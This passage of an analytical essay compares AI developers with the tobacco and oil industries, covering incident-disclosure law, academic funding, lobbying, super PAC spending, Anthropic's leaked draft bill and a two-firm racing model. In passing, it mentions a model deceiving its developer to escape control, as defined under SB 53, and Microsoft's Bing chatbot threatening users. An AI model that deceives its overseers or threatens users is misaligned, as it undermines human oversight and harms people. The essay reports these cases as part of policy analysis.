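Its definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm on that scale. A model's deception of its developer to escape control can also qualify, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

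Under that wording, the false police tip would not count, and most break-ins that injured nobody probably would not either. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore seem to have disclosed much of what happened in 2026 without being required to by this rule. Even when an incident qualifies, the company's report is exempt from California's public records law, and the public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

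SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or private safety groups. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, thinks it probably should not protect leaks to outside groups. A private group may be unable to keep dangerous information safe. But official channels are of limited use for reporting a danger that no law yet covers, which was the point of the 2024 letter.

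The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice under which they give the office a safety report on each such model. Meta refused to sign. Most of this information goes to regulators, not the public. European whistleblower law is broader than California's because it lets workers go public if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

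Regulators can also demand documents without waiting for a lawsuit to reach discovery. By early October 2026 California's attorney general had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan.

### Tobacco, oil and AI compared

Anthropic's oldest disclosed incident took about eight months to become public, while most of the best-known tobacco and oil documents took about three decades or more. The comparison favors AI developers because they are young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither could have kept a document hidden for thirty years. The same comparison made in 1960, seven years after Teague's survey, could not have included any of the famous tobacco papers.

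| | Tobacco | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who held the evidence** | Outside scientists on cancer; the companies on cigarette design | Outside scientists, with Exxon's own models about as accurate | Developers on unreleased models and most incidents; outsiders share the evidence on released models |
| **Who could check it** | Any epidemiologist on cancer; almost nobody outside on design | Any climate scientist | Any capable tester for released models; invited evaluators for internal ones; nobody yet for forecasts of extinction |
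| **What the companies published** | Denials, and research that mostly avoided the main question | Sound research in journals, doubt in advertisements | Warnings, test results and some incidents, with many details missing |
| **How long internal evidence took to come out** | 27 to about 40 years for the best-known documents | 14 to 38 years for the best-known documents, though Exxon published much of its science at the time | Up to about eight months for the dated incidents; unknown for anything still hidden |

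## AI companies' research funding, calls for evidence and lobbying

Critics accuse AI developers of copying cigarette makers and oil companies by paying academics, asking for more evidence before regulation, and lobbying to weaken laws. These practices are also common and often harmless. Engineering firms fund university research, honest scientists ask for more evidence, and charities lobby. The comparison therefore depends on details such as whether anyone hides the money and whether it changes what people say.

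### Money for academics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of computer science with tobacco companies' funding of medical research. Its title alludes to Philip Morris's Whitecoat Project. Abdalla and Abdalla checked which of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ties to any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

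| Professors | Grant or award from a company | Any tie, including past jobs, internships and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| The 135 who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| The 49 with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors who had published too little about their funding to classify. The count of grants and awards excluded 118 for this reason, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The 52% is probably too high, because one award on a website was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a fairly full CV. Professors who had written about AI ethics were no more likely to have received a grant than AI researchers in general, so there is no sign in these figures that companies were singling out people who study the harms.

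Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove intent, and no lawsuit had released technology companies' internal documents on the scale of the tobacco archive. They argue that money affects which questions academics ask even if nobody plans it. That is plausible, and the models of industrial selection show how it could happen, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the work of funded and unfunded researchers.

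Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote the paper, discloses that he had been an intern at Google and had received money from an institute that gets about a third of its funding from industry. He had a tie by the paper's criteria and still co-wrote an attack on the companies, so such ties don't always determine a researcher's conclusions.

Some of the individual cases they collected are better evidence. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it. Tobacco companies hid their research funding in a similar way, but on a far larger scale.

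Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the tobacco analogy partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might influence research. The analogy may make readers more alert to conflicts of interest, but it is not evidence that the industries are alike. They also accept that the harms of technology are harder to demonstrate than those of smoking, and that critics often need a company's permission to study its systems. Unlike cancer researchers, who could turn down tobacco money and carry on working, AI researchers who break with the companies may lose access to the systems they study.

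### Calls for more evidence

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom said regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

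Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar for evidence can stop people from gathering the evidence. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on what had caused it.
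2. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a rare disaster may give no warning in the statistics. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded.
3. Companies have a legal reason not to write down dangers, because people who sue them can obtain the documents.
4. If the law does not make developers look for dangers and record them, the evidence may never appear, and legislators can then cite its absence as a reason to keep waiting.

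Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, letting outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of these goals and the United States met one.

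Anthropic's January break-in supports the case for disclosure rules, because outsiders could not see the transcripts that recorded it. An AI developer that calls for more research may be the only one able to answer the question, whereas researchers outside the cigarette companies could find out whether smoking caused lung cancer.

But Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of registration "practically negligible", because a duty to write down dangers also gives company lawyers a reason to make every risk assessment vague. Their argument also doesn't settle whether Newsom should have signed SB 1047, since the bill contained both kinds of rules. He vetoed it, and a year later signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

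### Replies from the people they criticise

One article they criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. It says that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that the article's four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached.

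In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and a largely overlapping group wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, another of the original authors, also worked on a report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report cited the tobacco and oil industries as cautionary examples and recommended transparency rules, outside testing and whistleblower protection. The two camps therefore agree on most process regulation but still differ over how much proof a government needs before restricting what developers can build or release.

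The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply with Casper and colleagues. They argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against and no tested theory to derive them from. They conclude that governments should not base burdensome restrictions on such estimates. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and support measures such as incident reporting.

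Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate these probabilities, but that does not necessarily make them low. A government that acts only on risks it can quantify ignores the rest, but if it acted on every alarming guess, it could ban almost anything. The dispute is about which mistake would be worse, and more data on today's models may not resolve it.

Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of several quotations came from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this mainly shows that readers can't judge whether a demand for evidence is reasonable from its wording. The tobacco quotation is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, whereas nobody has evidence about AI catastrophes comparable to the evidence in that report.

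### Whether either side manufactures doubt

No document shows that Bommasani, Narayanan or Kapoor privately accepts a danger he publicly calls unproven, or that Casper and colleagues privately doubt the dangers they describe. This is only weak evidence that either side is sincere, since the tobacco companies' internal documents took decades to become public. Both sides choose examples that support their case, but neither hides a body of research that contradicts it.

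The two papers differ more on disclosure. The 2024 article has 17 authors, five of whom held company positions that it did not list. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one technology company. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors have unlisted affiliations but does not name them. The positions were public knowledge, unlike secret payments to a consultant, but a legislator who read only the article would not have known about them. The article therefore falls short of honest disagreement, which requires disclosure, though nothing else about it suggests manufactured doubt. Casper and co-authors list their universities and thank colleagues, but they do not say who funded their paper.

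In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued that scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) was then mostly honest intellectual debate. But he warned that companies could use it to avoid regulation, as the tobacco industry had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He expected this to work well because the subject is inherently uncertain and there are plenty of sceptics. Companies could simply promote the views of those who are sincere.

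The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fits part of Baum's forecast. Martin Casado, a partner there, has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. The firm invests in AI and has helped fund a political campaign against state AI laws. It has used scepticism politically, but without the concealment that made the tobacco campaign deceptive, since Casado wrote under the firm's name and readers could see his interest.

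### Counting signs of regulatory capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the industry's influence on regulation more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of them.

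Of the 100 articles, 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing articles about corporate influence. How the articles were chosen clearly had a large effect on the count. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters ones.

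The readers also had trouble applying the list. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal, but another team could well have reached a total far from 249.

The Reuters articles averaged 2.3 mechanisms each, but Birhane and colleagues did not compare AI with another industry. Applying the same list to articles about drug prices or car emissions would help show whether AI companies stand out from other large industries facing new rules. Without that comparison, the study can establish only that journalists reported these tactics, though it also gives other researchers a vocabulary for them.

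Capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry more than the public. A mechanism of capture can exist without that result, as when a company lobbies and loses. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how far capture had gone or what caused it, but they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their count does not support that conclusion, although other evidence might.

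In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments to US agencies about AI rules. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. This is the opposite of what one theory of regulatory capture predicts, which is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information.

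Tran and colleagues write that this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The criticism is fair for any company that made such calls and then cited nothing, but their business category includes every kind of company, not just AI developers, and a footnote count is a weak measure of quality. They also suggest that businesses were the most likely to cite their own research, but in their figures universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, against 16% for businesses. Their data do show that companies are not winning the argument in public comments through the volume of evidence they cite. Public comments cannot reveal what companies do through private meetings and campaign donations.

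### What the developers lobby for

Cigarette makers agreed on a common position at the Plaza Hotel in 1953, but AI developers have not agreed on one. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill and, after getting many of them, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported the bill.

AI companies have also split over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, while OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal rules that would replace state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as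 banning such laws, but a president cannot ban state laws by executive order alone.

Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for regulation. OpenAI had told officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not inherently high-risk. The lobbying was compatible with Altman's public position, despite the apparent conflict, because he wanted rules mainly for much more powerful models. The French developer Mistral also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a shareholder.

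| Developer | Federal lobbying in 2026 | SB 1047 in 2024 | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million, January–June | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed the ten-year bar in 2025; its 2026 draft bill would override some |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, January–June | Opposed | Asked in 2025 for federal rules to override them |
| Google | About $6.5 million, January–June | Opposed | Asked in 2025 for federal rules to override them |
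| Meta | $5.9 million, July–September | Opposed | Set up political funds in 2025 to fight them |

The half-year figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and Meta's from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The figures cover lobbying on every subject, and Google and Meta have many interests besides AI. Spending is growing faster at the newer companies, having nearly doubled at OpenAI and nearly tripled at Anthropic. From April to June, Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. In the next quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

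Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million for January to March. That is far less than the about $700 million that companies spent lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill.

### Rival funds in the 2026 midterms

The developers' disagreements are easiest to see in campaign money. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections), aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). That article describes the network as backed by OpenAI. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, specifies that much of the money came from an OpenAI executive and from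 investors in the company. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. Groups linked to Anthropic supported him and Leading the Future attacked him. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

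After that the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they changed tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although it had taken tens of millions of dollars from an AI developer. Candidates lose for many reasons, and a fund whose candidates lose may still deter other legislators from taking up AI regulation.

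Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If the allegation is right, the network resembles a front group in that one respect. But its general purpose and main backers are publicly known, unlike those of the tobacco industry's consultants on secondhand smoke.

Anthropic's donations have a commercial explanation too. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That may be Anthropic's reason, and Philip Morris probably had a similar one for supporting the 2009 tobacco law. But a company can want a rule both because it would hurt rivals and because it thinks the rule is good, so a commercial motive does not show whether legislators should adopt it.

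### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) and BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, summarise its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion of damage.
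- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- A federal judge, not an agency, would decide whether to halt the model.
- Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.
- Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
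- The bill would override certain state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) says the leak put the developer best known for promoting safety on the defensive. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its concern for safety.

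The word "imminent" supports his criticism. The draft would require the government to prove a kind of risk that nobody yet knows how to calculate, so the government might rarely be able to block a model. Requiring a judge's approval is easier to justify because it would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. The rule on payment is a weak safeguard. If developers can choose their evaluators, a lenient firm will get more work even though no fee depends on a result. Industrial selection similarly rewards scientists whose methods suit the sponsor.

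Overriding state disclosure laws is the part of the draft that most resembles the cigarette labelling act of 1965, which combined a weak federal rule with a bar on stronger state ones. It is also in some tension with Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year bar proposed in 2025, though the two positions are compatible because that proposal offered no federal rules in exchange and the draft does. Outside evaluators with a duty to report would also be a more useful safeguard than the 1965 label. But state incident reporting is process regulation, which produces the evidence that stricter laws would need, so a weaker federal version would deprive Congress of some of that evidence.

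Anthropic did not deny that the draft was its own. A spokesperson said it represented proposals that the company had been promoting openly since June. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a longer defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that legislators had wanted to see the proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law. He said some proposals, such as Amodei's recent ideas about pacing AI development, were too new to include. Mowshowitz replied that legislators treat a company's bill as what the company is asking for, so a modest draft becomes the starting point for negotiation.

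Mowshowitz's point is persuasive, because a legislator who wants to look tough on AI is unlikely to start with more than the most safety-minded developer requested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company responded to the criticism within four days of the leak by promising to rewrite part of the bill. Philip Morris's private plans for regulation, by contrast, became public only after years of litigation.

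## Why AI developers warn of dangers and keep building

Many people at AI developers say publicly that their products may not be safe, so confidence in the products is a weaker explanation for the companies' lobbying for mild rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, but he stayed at Anthropic, which kept building AI.

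### Five explanations

Many insiders say they believe the warnings but are caught in a race. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He still steers OpenAI's research towards AI that improves itself, because he thinks there is no other way to stay at the frontier. His strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI.

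*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction made these problems look small and let companies present themselves as the only people able to control AI. He contrasts this with the Plaza Hotel plan, in which cigarette makers asked for more research into a harm that was already happening. He doubts that AI executives secretly agreed on the strategy and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked.

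Other critics regard the warnings as advertising, because saying that a machine could end the world also suggests that it is powerful. The website The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, and that doing so set its product apart.

The warnings could also be an attempt to get rules that burden rivals, because a large company can afford audits that a start-up cannot. Or they could protect developers from later blame, because a company that has warned everybody can say it hid nothing. *The real reason companies are warning*, an opinion piece in The Independent on the 2023 extinction statement, objected that the signers made the risk seem natural and inevitable, as if they were not choosing to build the technology.

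None of this settles whether the danger is real. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a web supplement to a book that argues for halting the race, points out that nobody can work out what AI will do by debating executives’ schemes.

### A two-firm example

"We can't stop because the others won't" sounds like an excuse, but it can be a consistent position. Suppose that two firms, A and B, are building the same dangerous technology. The chance of disaster is 20% if both build, 18% if only one does, and 2% if neither does, because somebody else might. Each firm counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 and the profit from building as a gain of 100. Firm A can then expect:

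| | B builds | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 100 − 200 = −100 | 100 − 180 = −80 |
| **A stops** | 0 − 180 = −180 | 0 − 20 = −20 |

If B is building, A does better to build as well. Stopping alone would lower the risk by two percentage points, which is worth 20 to A, and would cost A 100 in profit. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −100, although both would prefer the −20 they would get by stopping together. A firm should stop only if

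(fall in risk from its own stopping) × (loss in a disaster) > profit given up

This rule does not depend on the overall level of danger. If the risks were 40% with two builders and 38% with one, A would still build. But a joint stop would be worth 280 to A instead of 80, so a firm that expects more danger has more reason to campaign for an agreement but no more reason to stop alone.

Several changes would make stopping worthwhile:

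- **A has a long lead.** If B could not catch up for years, A's stopping might cut the risk by 12 points, which is worth 120.
- **B stops, and A can check that it has.** A's stopping then cuts the risk from 18% to 2%, which is worth 160.
- **Building pays less.** A penalty of more than 80 would make stopping the better choice even while B builds.
- **A cares more about the disaster.** At a loss above 5,000, even two points are worth more than the profit.

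The last change is a problem for developers who say they fear extinction. A difference of two percentage points in the risk of killing everyone amounts to more than 160 million expected deaths, and no profit could justify that to someone who cared about the victims. A sincere and decent firm therefore has to believe that stopping on its own would barely reduce the danger, or would increase it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that one developer's pause could add to the risk if others carried on without strong protections, because the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. In the example, if A's stopping raised the risk from 20% to 21%, A should build even at no profit. But nobody can measure a one-point difference, and every firm can tell itself that it is the careful one.

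Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The firms in the table have an easier problem, because A would stop if it knew that B had. Their situation would become a prisoner's dilemma if the only remaining builder took the whole market and earned 200, because A would then get 20 by building and −20 by stopping. Reliable inspections would be enough to get the firms in the table to stop, but firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also need to face penalties for building.

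Anthropic's policy assumes something like the easier case. The company promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it is clearly ahead, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet done the same. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

### Why a cigarette maker could not warn

A cigarette maker could have made the same excuse. If Philip Morris had closed in 1961, most of its customers would have switched brands. The industries differ more in how warnings affect sales. Smokers who believed the warnings could protect themselves by quitting, so the companies' profits depended on smokers not believing them. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone is no safer after cancelling a subscription, because the disaster would also reach people who never used AI. Oil companies were in between. Drivers who accepted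 the science still needed petrol, so the companies had more to fear from new laws than from lost customers.

AI developers can therefore warn of extinction without losing many sales, so their warnings are weak evidence of sincerity. Harm to users is closer to the tobacco case, because parents who think a chatbot is endangering their child can take it away. Technology companies have been more defensive about such harms. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, and Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence of addiction was too weak to blame their products.

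### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Costly acts | Binding rules on the company itself | Private views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief in a race | Some, but few that would lose the race | Support, if the rules bind rivals too | As worried as in public |
| Distraction from present harms | None | Support on distant harms, resistance on present ones | Less worried |
| Advertising | None that reduce sales | Resistance | Less worried |
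| Burdening rivals | Only those that cost rivals more | Support for rules that large firms can afford | Could be either |
| Protection from blame | Publishing warnings and reports | Support for rules that limit liability | Could be either |

**Sacrifices.** OpenAI lost training time through its pauses in 2026. Anthropic gave up government business when it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A company that used ethics only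 as advertising would probably have given in. However, the refusal may have pleased other customers, and it concerned how people use AI more than the risk of losing control of it.

That same February, Anthropic withdrew a more demanding promise, to make its own models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Another of the company's reasons, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. The race explanation predicts this retreat, but so does the suspicion that the company kept its promise only while doing so was easy.

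Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Yet Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This counts against the explanation that developers keep building because they are in a race, since a firm that wants to slow down with its rivals should welcome audits that apply to all of them. Pachocki may be sincere even if OpenAI's lobbyists have other aims.

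OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which is the best evidence for the blame explanation because it would give developers legal protection partly in return for publishing safety documents. The bill would protect a developer from liability if its model helped to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or to cause $1 billion of property damage. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

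In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking for laws to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders, as The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026) reports. Screening is a sensible precaution, but the laws would bind DNA sellers and cost AI developers almost nothing.

The idea that developers want to crush small competitors has less support. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, as SB 53 mostly does. A large developer might still want rules that would slow another large one.

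In a more direct test of the developers, Bores, Gounardes and three other state legislators (2026) asked them on 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, to immediately negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outsiders checking compliance. The firms in the example would accept this request. Real companies have some reason to hesitate, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers. The July statement was more cautious. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, notes that its signers asked the US government to support work on the tools for a slowdown but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

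A few months before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, according to *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026). He had no AI model to advertise then. That May, he gave the race explanation in an email to Elon Musk, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is closer to the kind of document that exposed the cigarette makers, because Altman wrote it privately, seven years before ChatGPT. But Musk was a possible funder who already feared AI, so Altman had a reason to say this to him whether or not he believed it.

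People who leave AI developers also tend to accuse them of recklessness, not of inventing the danger. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), an insider describes senior employees as generally more worried than junior ones. Tobacco companies' private papers, by contrast, were more alarming than their public statements. However, employees who think the warnings are hype may have less reason to resign or speak up.

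Anthropic repeated the warning in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, published on 26 October, telling investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers include everything, which makes the section weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down considerably. If Anthropic mainly used the danger to impress investors, it would have had more reason to play it up.

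The advertising explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's complaints about public fear. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the industry needed to explain much better why AI will be good for people, according to *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*.

Kayser-Bril's explanation also fits Meta poorly. Few AI developers had more to gain from distracting people from present harms, yet Mark Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 call for a moratorium on new language models observed it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, who was starting his own AI company, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed. The final AI Act kept its rules on present harms such as discrimination and added duties on the most capable models. The warnings may still have taken time and press coverage away from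 present harms, whatever the executives intended.

### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that cyberattacks using AI would become far more common within months, and that hospitals and water plants were at risk. They asked every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses, and governments to pay for defence and widen access to capable models. AI developers were to provide access, funding, training and practical help. The signers did not ask for any binding limit on what developers may build or release.

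Google, OpenAI and over 100 companies sent a letter warning about AI, but Gil (2026) observed in *Google, OpenAI and Over 100 Companies Call for More Action* that their main solution was more AI. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the letter hypocritical because the same companies were paying lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, he argued that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action also justifies binding rules and independent oversight. He also objected that the plan would further enrich the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

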